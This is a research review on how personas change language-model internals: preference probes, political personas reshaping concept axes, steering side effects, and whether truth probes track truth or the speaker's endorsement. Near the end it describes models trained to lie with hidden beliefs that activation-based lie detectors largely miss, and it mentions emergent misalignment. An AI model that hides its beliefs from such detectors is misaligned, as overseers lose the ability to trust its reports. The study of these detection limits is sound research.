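Language models may represent unfamiliar personas differently from familiar ones. In a network trained on three common sources and 1,024 rare ones, activations for entirely new sources were nearly perpendicular to the common sources' task vectors, and the network relied on running statistics of the text instead. *Where is the Mind?* suggests that a language model's personas are stable regions in a space spanned by several persona vectors. If rare author types resemble the new sources, a space built from common personas would miss them.

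### A scale of preference that personas share

The best evidence for a shared scale comes from a study of which tasks personas prefer. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had the post-trained Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story. They used the choices to score how much the model preferred each task, then fitted a linear probe to predict the scores from the activation at the end of the prompt. They did this for the default Assistant and for six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty.

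When a probe trained on the Assistant read the evil character's activations, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil character's preferences, even though the two personas' preferences correlated at −0.15. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its correlation should have been about −0.15 too. In all 42 combinations of one persona for training and another for testing, the probe did better than expected from the similarity between the two personas' preferences.

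A correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variance, though, and the probes remained strongly biased toward the persona they were trained on. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one prompted persona and applied it to another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and at only 0.43 with the second's. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. The personas seem to have something in common, which a probe trained on a single persona picks up mixed with that persona's own tastes.

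In experiments closer to opinions, the researchers turned survey questions from OpinionQA into first-person claims. They had Gemma and a larger post-trained model, Qwen 3.5 122B, state these claims as a Democrat or a Republican. In Qwen, switching the persona's party reversed which side's claims the probe scored higher. In Gemma, the probe separated the two sides' claims clearly under the Democrat persona but hardly at all under the Republican one.

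Steering gave much larger effects than probing. At layer 23 of 62 in Gemma, the researchers added the Assistant's preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Across the six personas, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 5% at the strongest negative setting to 95% at the strongest positive one. Steering could make the evil character choose harmless tasks, so the direction does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. In open conversation, the same direction raised the evil character's average rating for evil from 3.1 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. This difference is expected if the personas share one preference scale, because moving up that scale means more of whatever the current persona values. But some of the evil character's increase came from the model refusing less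 often to play the part.

### More than one direction

The activations contain more than one preference direction. Gilg and colleagues removed the first and fitted a second probe to what was left, then a third. On familiar topics, the later probes predicted preferences almost as well as the first, but on new topics they did far worse. Across personas, the second direction predicted preferences nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The third worked for personas with positive tastes (about 0.50) but did poorly for those whose prompts reversed the model's usual preferences (about 0.16). Describing how personas differ in their preferences therefore takes at least two dimensions.

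The first direction isn't necessary for the model's choices either, although adding it is enough to control them. When the researchers removed it from every token while Gemma was choosing, 98 to 99% of the choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Other directions probably carry the same information as the first.

The sharing may also be less general than the Gemma results suggest. In Qwen, steering moved choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, although the pilot used just ten pairs of tasks. Gilg and colleagues also trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it. Probes trained on either the sadist or the Assistant did not transfer to the other, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Eleven milder characters trained into Llama 3.1 8B did share preference information with the original model, so training a persona into the weights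 doesn't always prevent this sharing.

### How political personas rearrange concepts

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether a persona changes the relations among concepts. They told the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B to respond either as "an American liberal Democrat" or as "an American conservative Republican", and compared these conditions with an empty system prompt and one that asked for a helpful AI assistant. In each condition, they asked the model about 9,493 common words, using prompts such as "What does [word] mean to you?" For each word, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, and averaged it over five wordings of the prompt.

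They also built 33 semantic axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. Each axis is the average difference between the two words in ten pairs of opposites, measured separately under each persona. An earlier paper, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026), found that the relations among such axes resemble those in people's ratings of words.

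With no system prompt, a word's position between liberal and conservative was almost uncorrelated with its position between good and bad (r = 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (r = 0.75). Under the conservative persona, the link reversed, and words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (r = 0.79). These figures are for layer 24 of 32. In the earliest layers, the link was weak and similar under every prompt. The reversal appeared about halfway through the layers and then grew.

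The angles between the axes changed too, which a pure offset could not have caused:

| Concepts | Cosine, liberal persona | Cosine, conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and us | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Liberal and good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Liberal and strong | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| Hard and conservative | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Hard and good | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Hard and strong | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The word correlations and the cosines are largely the same finding. If words were spread evenly in all directions, the correlation between their positions on two axes would equal the cosine between those axes.

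The largest changes show that each persona favors its own side, which is the easiest thing to learn about partisans. The smaller changes show less obvious associations. Under the liberal persona, for example, "collective" was fairly close to "good" and "successful" (0.29 and 0.38), while under the conservative persona it was nearly unrelated to either.

Because the activation was taken just before the reply, the axes might reflect what the model is about to say more than how it represents the word. Kozlowski and colleagues checked this by averaging over all the tokens after the system prompt. The differences between the personas kept nearly the same pattern (r = 0.95) but were about half as large. The rearrangement is therefore present throughout the prompt and strongest just before the reply.

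With no persona, the correlation is 0.02, nearly midway between the two personas' values of 0.75 and −0.79, measured in the same direction. A model that averaged over both kinds of author would give this result, but so would a model with no link between politics and value until a persona creates one. With a prompt for a helpful assistant, the correlation was 0.21, a slight lean to the liberal side.

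### The match with partisan text

If a liberal or conservative persona prompt makes a model use concepts as that side does, the differences between the two personas should also appear between the two sides' writing. To test this, Kozlowski and colleagues trained word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, on 69 million tokens of liberal news articles, podcasts and campaign emails, and separately on 69 million tokens of conservative ones. For each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the conservative cosine from the liberal one, both in word2vec and in the language model. The two sets of differences correlated at 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.64 on average across eight post-trained models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The language models' differences correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.84.

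They cautiously suggest that a persona prompt gives the model a set of relations much like the one it would have learned from that side's texts alone. The correlation leaves some doubt about how similar the two sets are, because a few extreme points can produce much of a correlation. The liberal–conservative axis is part of only 32 of the 528 pairs, but its cosines changed by up to 1.00, compared with an average change of about 0.10 over all pairs. Recalculating the correlation without those 32 pairs would show how well the models match partisans on anything other than affection for their own party.

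### Side effects of steering

Moving an activation along one axis also moves it along any other axis that isn't perpendicular to it:

movement along g = movement along f × cosine(f, g)

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) and the earlier paper by Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the side effects of steering follow this rule when the model has no persona. Kozlowski and colleagues steered Llama along one axis, by a third of the activation's length, while it judged which end of a second axis a word was closer to. They repeated this for all 1,056 ordered pairs of axes and 1,000 words. If the persona changes the cosines, it should change the side effects too.

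| Cosines used to predict the side effects | Correlation, liberal persona | Correlation, conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The persona's own | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The helpful assistant's | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona's | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The persona's own cosines predicted the effects of steering best, but the opposite persona's still did fairly well, since most relations among concepts hardly depend on politics. Comparing only the differences between the personas gives a sharper test. When two axes were closer together under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along one also tended to have a larger effect on judgements about the other (r = 0.69). The rearrangement therefore affects how the model answers, at least when researchers steer it along these axes.

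### Truth and morality probes under a persona

In the last experiment, Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and moral acceptability with no persona, then applied them unchanged under the political personas. The data consisted of uncontroversial statements, with 9,192 true and false claims based on Wikipedia and 8,000 acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as calling in sick honestly or lying about being sick. They held out 1,840 of the claims and 400 of the actions for testing. They used three kinds of probe: an ordinary linear probe, one based on eight features from a sparse autoencoder, and one built from the vectors of words such as "true" and "false".

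On these test statements, the probes were 94 to 99% accurate without a persona and stayed accurate with one. The autoencoder probe for truth dropped the most, from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

Probe readings for controversial statements differed greatly between personas. For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% on all three probes. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability of being acceptable ranged across the probes from 3 to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97% under the conservative one.

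The conservative persona had less influence on conservative factual claims. The probes still marked many of them as false, and the model's answers were similar. Even as a conservative, it rarely denied climate change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split during role-play, where readings reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but not for general facts.

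### Where the accounts fit together

An offset in early layers can become a rearrangement in later ones. Let p be 1 if the persona is a Republican and t be 1 if the question is about immigration, and suppose the stream holds the two side by side, as the offset account says. One MLP neuron could then compute

output = ReLU(p + t − 1)

This is 1 only when both are present, so the neuron can change a Republican's answer about immigration without affecting the answer about taxes. The depths roughly fit such a handover, since Xu's sums began to fail around the middle of the network, about where the reversal of "liberal" and "good" appeared. But the two studies used different models and very different personas, and the good fit of Xu's sums in early layers has another possible explanation, given above. Measuring both effects in one model would show whether the first turns into the second.

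The shared scale and the rearrangement can describe the same change. Suppose the direction for "good" stays where it is while the direction for "liberal" turns from 67° to 118° away from it (cosines of 0.39 and −0.47). A fixed probe for "good" would still work for ordinary actions but would give reversed readings for political ones, much as the morality probes did. The two accounts differ only if "good" itself turns, because a probe fitted under one persona would then fail under another. Gilg and colleagues found partial transfer, which suggests that their preference direction turns somewhat but not completely.

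The changed angles do rule out a pure offset in the second half of the network, at least for political personas in these models.

Nearly all of this evidence, including every result above about personas, comes from post-trained models. The exceptions come from Yan and colleagues, who trained small transformers only to predict the next token and also tested simple word tasks, such as translating into French, in models including the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B. In these experiments too, the activation moved towards the right task vector as the model saw more examples.

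Word2vec gives one reason to expect the political rearrangement in base models. It learns only from which words occur near each other, with no instructions and no Assistant, but its liberal and conservative versions differed in much the same way as the personas. Ordinary text therefore contains these relations. However, word2vec needed a separate model for each side, while a base model would have to learn both sets of relations and infer from the text which one applies.

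## Whether a persona changes what the model represents as true

Truth probes trained without a persona gave very different readings for controversial claims once the model played a liberal or a conservative. Researchers often take a truth probe's reading as what the model itself treats as true, whoever is speaking. When the reading changes, the persona's belief may have replaced the default, which is what the model represents as true when the prompt names no persona. The default may instead remain in a form this probe can't read, or the character's beliefs may have moved only part of the way from false to true.

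### Early probes for other people's beliefs

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for separate representations of what is true in a story and what a character in it believes. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version of the story. They followed each version with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the activations of every attention head in a post-trained Mistral 7B at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

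Linear probes could predict whether the statement was true from many heads, especially in the middle layers. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a small group of middle-layer heads passed 80% accuracy. Noor believes the true statement after seeing the swap and the false one otherwise, so truth alone predicts Noor's belief half the time. A linear probe given truth and whether Noor saw the swap as two separate features could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. The heads above 80% had therefore probably already combined the two, though choosing the best of 1,024 heads inflates their scores a little.

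When the character's belief was false, Mistral identified that belief correctly 33% of the time. Adding the direction for "the character believes this but it is false" raised accuracy to 66%, while adding a random direction left it at 33%. Adding the direction from the simpler probe for the character's belief did not help (30%), even though that probe could decode the belief well from some attention heads.

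Noor is someone the model reads about, whereas a persona is someone it writes as. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, came closer to the second case. They tested methods that look for a model's knowledge without any labels, including contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues had proposed. It shows the model each question with "yes" and with "no" as the answer, and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities that minimize

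loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

The first term makes the probabilities add up to one, and the second rewards confidence. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any property that divides questions into two groups can satisfy both terms, although the hope was that few things in a network besides knowledge would. A probe that outputs 1 and 0 for questions in one group, and 0 and 1 for the rest, has a loss of zero whatever the groups are.

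They then added a character to a set of film reviews. Each prompt to the base model Chinchilla 70B described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied, and included a randomly chosen verdict from her on the review. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's verdict accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. In a subtler version, example answers showed that Alice always misclassified companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

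Probes trained on the correct labels still worked, so the character's opinion was more prominent than the correct answer but hadn't erased it. Farquhar and colleagues add that the unsupervised probe may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer, not an opinion. They expect the same difficulty with better methods, because features for the beliefs of different political groups and cultures would help a model predict web text.

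### Historical personas and a partial shift

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used labelled probes and 15 personas, including historical figures such as Darwin and generic characters from a given era. Each persona had 120 false statements that people of its era believed and 120 on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. For example, Darwin's contemporaries accepted the false statement "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." A probe that tracks only truth should score both kinds of statement alike.

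The researchers gave the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B these personas in four ways: describing the character in the prompt, listing up to 32 facts about the character's life, fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character, and Open Character Training. This last method, the most intensive, trains the model to prefer replies that fit a written account of the character's worldview, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, the researchers also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful in unrelated areas.

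They trained the probes on 1,600 ordinary true and false statements and rescaled the readings so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1. They also tested how firmly each model held to a false claim. They put the claim in the model's own earlier reply and then objected that many experts disagree, or asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Change in probe reading | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
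|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover period beliefs. The third covers other falsehoods, and its probe reading comes from those about historical atrocities, so it is only loosely comparable with the first two. The first two rows show a striking difference between what a model says and what it maintains when challenged. After training on answers in character, Llama gave the character's identity 98% of the time when asked who it was, but it dropped most period beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. It defended 65% of the statements that were true and accepted in the persona's time, and 0.5% of the falsehoods the persona would have rejected.

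After the same training, period beliefs had an average reading of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths of the period. If the change was 0.05, period beliefs started at about 0.38. They were already more than a third of the way to true before the model took on a persona, perhaps because old theories sound plausible or because many texts state them.

The evidence that personas favour period beliefs in particular depends on the probe. With a probe trained on the original model, all four methods lowered the readings less for period beliefs than for the matched falsehoods. When the probe was retrained on each fine-tuned model, this difference disappeared for training on answers in character (−0.03) but remained for Open Character Training (0.20).

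A second test uses truths that the persona would have rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin. If the persona's beliefs had replaced the default ones, the probe's readings for these truths should fall. Prompts, lists of facts and training on in-character answers produced no detectable fall. Open Character Training did produce one on Llama, and it also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. But the fall appears only with the retrained probe, whose direction had a cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original. The original truth direction may no longer be the right one to read after such intensive training.

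On this evidence, a prompted persona leaves most of the default belief in place. The probe readings also weakly predict behaviour (r = 0.21). The chance that a model defended a period belief rose from about 7% when the reading was one standard deviation below average to about 27% when it was one above.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues found much larger changes in the post-trained Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. They then measured the margin, which is the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over the questions. A negative margin means the probe tends to score wrong answers higher than correct ones.

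Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was opposite day and to reverse its answers. After two reversed examples, the probe's margin for new science questions became negative. The probe, trained on ordinary answers, had evidently learned something closer to which answer the model was supposed to give than to which answer was true. They then retrained the probe with opposite-day prompts included, labelling each answer by whether it was actually true, so that the probe's direction could not depend on the instruction.

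During conversations, this improved probe's readings still reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, but they hardly changed for questions about general science. In one conversation, a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The model's answers showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, the earliest point at which the probe could reliably detect factuality.

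The researchers replayed these conversations from scripts that Gemma hadn't written, but a conversation that Gemma produced itself had a similar effect. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings switched depending on which side was speaking. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings, although the model appeared as its author.

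The model hasn't lost a belief if that belief returns whenever the other side speaks. But its activations may not contain both beliefs at once, because it could recompute each one from its weights as the speaker changes. The effect was also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so results from small models may understate the effect.

The position of the probe may explain part of the contrast with the historical personas. Lampinen and colleagues probed an answer the character had just given, whereas *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* probed statements in the user's message. However, moving the statements to the model's own message made little difference in that study. The content of the prompts may matter more, since the conversation about chakras contains long arguments for the claims being tested, while a prompt that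 describes Darwin need not mention the aether.

### Whether the answer depends on the reading

Neither study tested whether the probe's direction causes the persona's answers. Ghosh (2026) tested this in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, using Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models prompted to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. Without the persona, the models said that 3 to 6% of the falsehoods believed in that period were true. With it, they said that 41 to 89% were true, and the truth probes' readings for these falsehoods also shifted towards true. But a persona prompt could raise the readings for every statement, so the useful comparison is with falsehoods that a scholar in 1500 would also have rejected.

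Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations and measured how much of the persona's effect on the answers was left:

share carried by the direction = 1 − (persona's effect after removal) / (persona's effect before)

Suppose the persona raises the log odds of agreeing that the Sun goes round the Earth from −3 to 1, an effect of 4. If removing the direction leaves an effect of 3.6, the direction carried 10% of the effect. In Ghosh's models, it carried between 0 and 13%.

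A second probe, at the position where the model gives its answer, produced readings that correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but the probe's direction carried only 1 to 18% of the persona's effect. Ghosh found similar results when the model wrote full sentences and when the persona came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

A probe's reading can predict the model's answer this well without causing it if the persona changes both. The prompt about 1500 shifts the activations in many ways. One shift could change the probe's reading while others lead the model to say that the Sun goes round the Earth. The probe would then detect the change in the answer, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model answered this way because it had come to represent the claim as true.

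But the removal test also has a weakness, because other directions may carry the same information, as they probably did for preferences in the study by Gilg and colleagues. Ghosh tested only linear probes and is less certain about the mechanism than about the persona's effect. So the result rules out these directions as the main route from persona to answer, but the model may still use a representation of truth that is spread more widely.

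### A default side that the answer hides

Contested questions have no correct answer for a truth probe to find, but a model may still favour one side by default. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested this on 220 questions, from cancelling student debt to choosing software tools. They identified the side each model favoured by making it choose six times. Then they asked it to argue for a given side, or to help a user who already leaned towards one. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to 4 for how strongly it backed either side.

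When asked to argue for a side, all six models argued for it at nearly full strength and showed almost no sign of their own side. When the user asked for help on public policy, the post-trained Ministral 14B followed the user's lean almost perfectly. Even so, a linear probe in the middle of the network predicted with 88% accuracy whether the user's lean matched the model's own side, against a baseline of 53%.

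Probes trained on one subject also worked on the others, so they probably detect a general signal of agreement rather than just whether the user leaned left or right. Political leaning could be enough for a probe to do well on policy, where a model's choices probably follow a political pattern, but it would help little with software tools. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly track the Assistant persona in general.

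The signal's effect was tested by pushing the activations away from the model's own side. Qwen3.8-27B's replies to users who wanted help moved from 1.29 in favour of its own side to 1.76 against it. Ministral's replies also reversed, while Muse Glimmer 30B's barely moved. The full push was three times the natural gap between agreement and disagreement, and it garbled about half of Ministral's replies. A push half that size left 96% of Ministral's replies readable and still moved them in the same direction.

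However, deleting the direction changed nothing. If Pradhan and colleagues had run only that test, the signal would have seemed unused. Ghosh's result therefore needs the matching experiment, which is to push a model with no persona along the truth direction. If the model then endorsed the beliefs of 1500, the direction could influence answers even though the persona normally works through other routes.

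The same push had little effect when the model had to argue for an assigned side. So a model can clearly represent its own position and use that representation for one kind of request but not another.

In this study, the Assistant was always the speaker. It argued for positions it hadn't chosen, but no prompt told it to be someone else, and probes could still read its default side. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, the speaker's character changed, and the probe readings changed with it. One explanation for both results is that the probes track what the current speaker endorses.

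### Three explanations of a truth probe's reading

Endorsement by the speaker is one of three things a truth probe might track. Another is truth itself, as far as the model knows it. The third is how commonly people say something. Ordinary training data can't separate them. "Paris is in France" is true, the Assistant would endorse it, and many texts state or imply it, while the opposite holds for "Paris is in Japan". If a probe's score is a weighted sum,

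score = a × truth + b × endorsement + c × commonness

and all three are 1 for the true statements in the training set and 0 for the false ones, training fixes only the total a + b + c. Any split between the three fits equally well.

Other statements pull them apart. The table gives the reading that each explanation predicts, first with no persona and then with the scholar of 1500:

| Statement | Truth | Speaker's endorsement | Commonness |
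|---|---|---|---|
| Period belief: the Sun goes round the Earth | Low, low | Low, high | Medium, medium |
| Truth the scholar rejects: the Earth goes round the Sun | High, high | High, low | High, high |
| Modern misconception: people use a tenth of their brains | Low, low | Low, low | High, high |
| Little-known truth the scholar accepts | High, high | High, high | Low, low |

Ghosh's result for period beliefs fits the endorsement explanation. The second row fits it badly, because prompting personas in the historical study did not detectably lower the probe readings for truths those personas would reject. Period beliefs start at about 0.38, which suggests that how common a belief is, or at least how plausible, has some influence. None of the three explanations accounts for all of this evidence, and the probes may well track a mixture of them.

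Farquhar and colleagues found that their unsupervised probes did poorly on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, when Chinchilla received a plain prompt, but did better when the prompt introduced a careful professor who avoids common myths. The instructions to take each question literally also helped on their own. This is a hint that truth becomes more prominent in the activations when the text implies a careful author, much as the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues would predict. But the results were less consistent with other models.

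Commonness can also be measured in context, as how likely a text of this kind is to make the claim. A book by a scholar of 1500 is more likely than a modern one to put the Earth at the centre, so this version makes nearly the same predictions as endorsement. The predictions differ when people say what they don't believe, as liars, actors and debaters do. Opposite day was such a case, and the first probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained followed the expected answer. The probe that Pradhan and colleagues trained passed a similar test, because its output matched the Assistant's own side while the Assistant argued for the other.

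*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers a more direct argument against endorsement. Its probe, trained to separate period beliefs from falsehoods the persona would have rejected, had a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the numbers in an activation vary together, so perpendicular probes can still have correlated scores. For example, if two of these numbers each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, a probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to one that reads only the second, but their scores have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8. The correlation between the two probes' scores on the same statements would be more informative than the angle between their directions.

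A persona may also rotate the truth direction itself. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) found that the direction for a character trait such as assertiveness depends on the model's persona, and that probes for these traits work better under some personas than others. If the truth direction also depends on the persona, a fixed probe could give the wrong reading even though the default belief hadn't changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because truth probes stayed accurate on uncontroversial statements under political personas, and on general science in the conversations about chakras.

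To test whether a default belief survives, researchers could train the probe on difficult cases, including misconceptions, little-known truths, and claims that various personas accept or reject, all labelled by actual truth. They would then test it on new personas and new topics. If the probe still marked the scholar's astronomy as false, the activations would contain the default belief even while the model played the scholar. If even this probe failed, it would be more plausible that the persona had replaced the default belief, though the belief could remain in a form that linear probes can't read. Lampinen and colleagues took a first step by including opposite day in the training set. Their probe then failed on chakras, but training on one extra context does little to prepare a probe for all the roles a model can play.

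Such a test also needs models whose beliefs the researcher knows. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained to lie in earlier experiments did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm in the models' written reasoning. Lie detectors that read activations did much worse on these than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

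Most of these experiments used post-trained models, which have the Assistant as a default speaker, whereas base models have no default speaker. If a base model follows the mixture formula, a probe's reading for an unattributed claim, such as that people use only a tenth of their brains, could reflect how many writers would make that claim. What looks like the model's own belief would be the population average. The two should differ most on widely shared misconceptions, so these would be the best place to start testing base models with labelled probes. Farquhar and colleagues did test base models on misconceptions, but their main probes were unsupervised and found whatever feature was most prominent.
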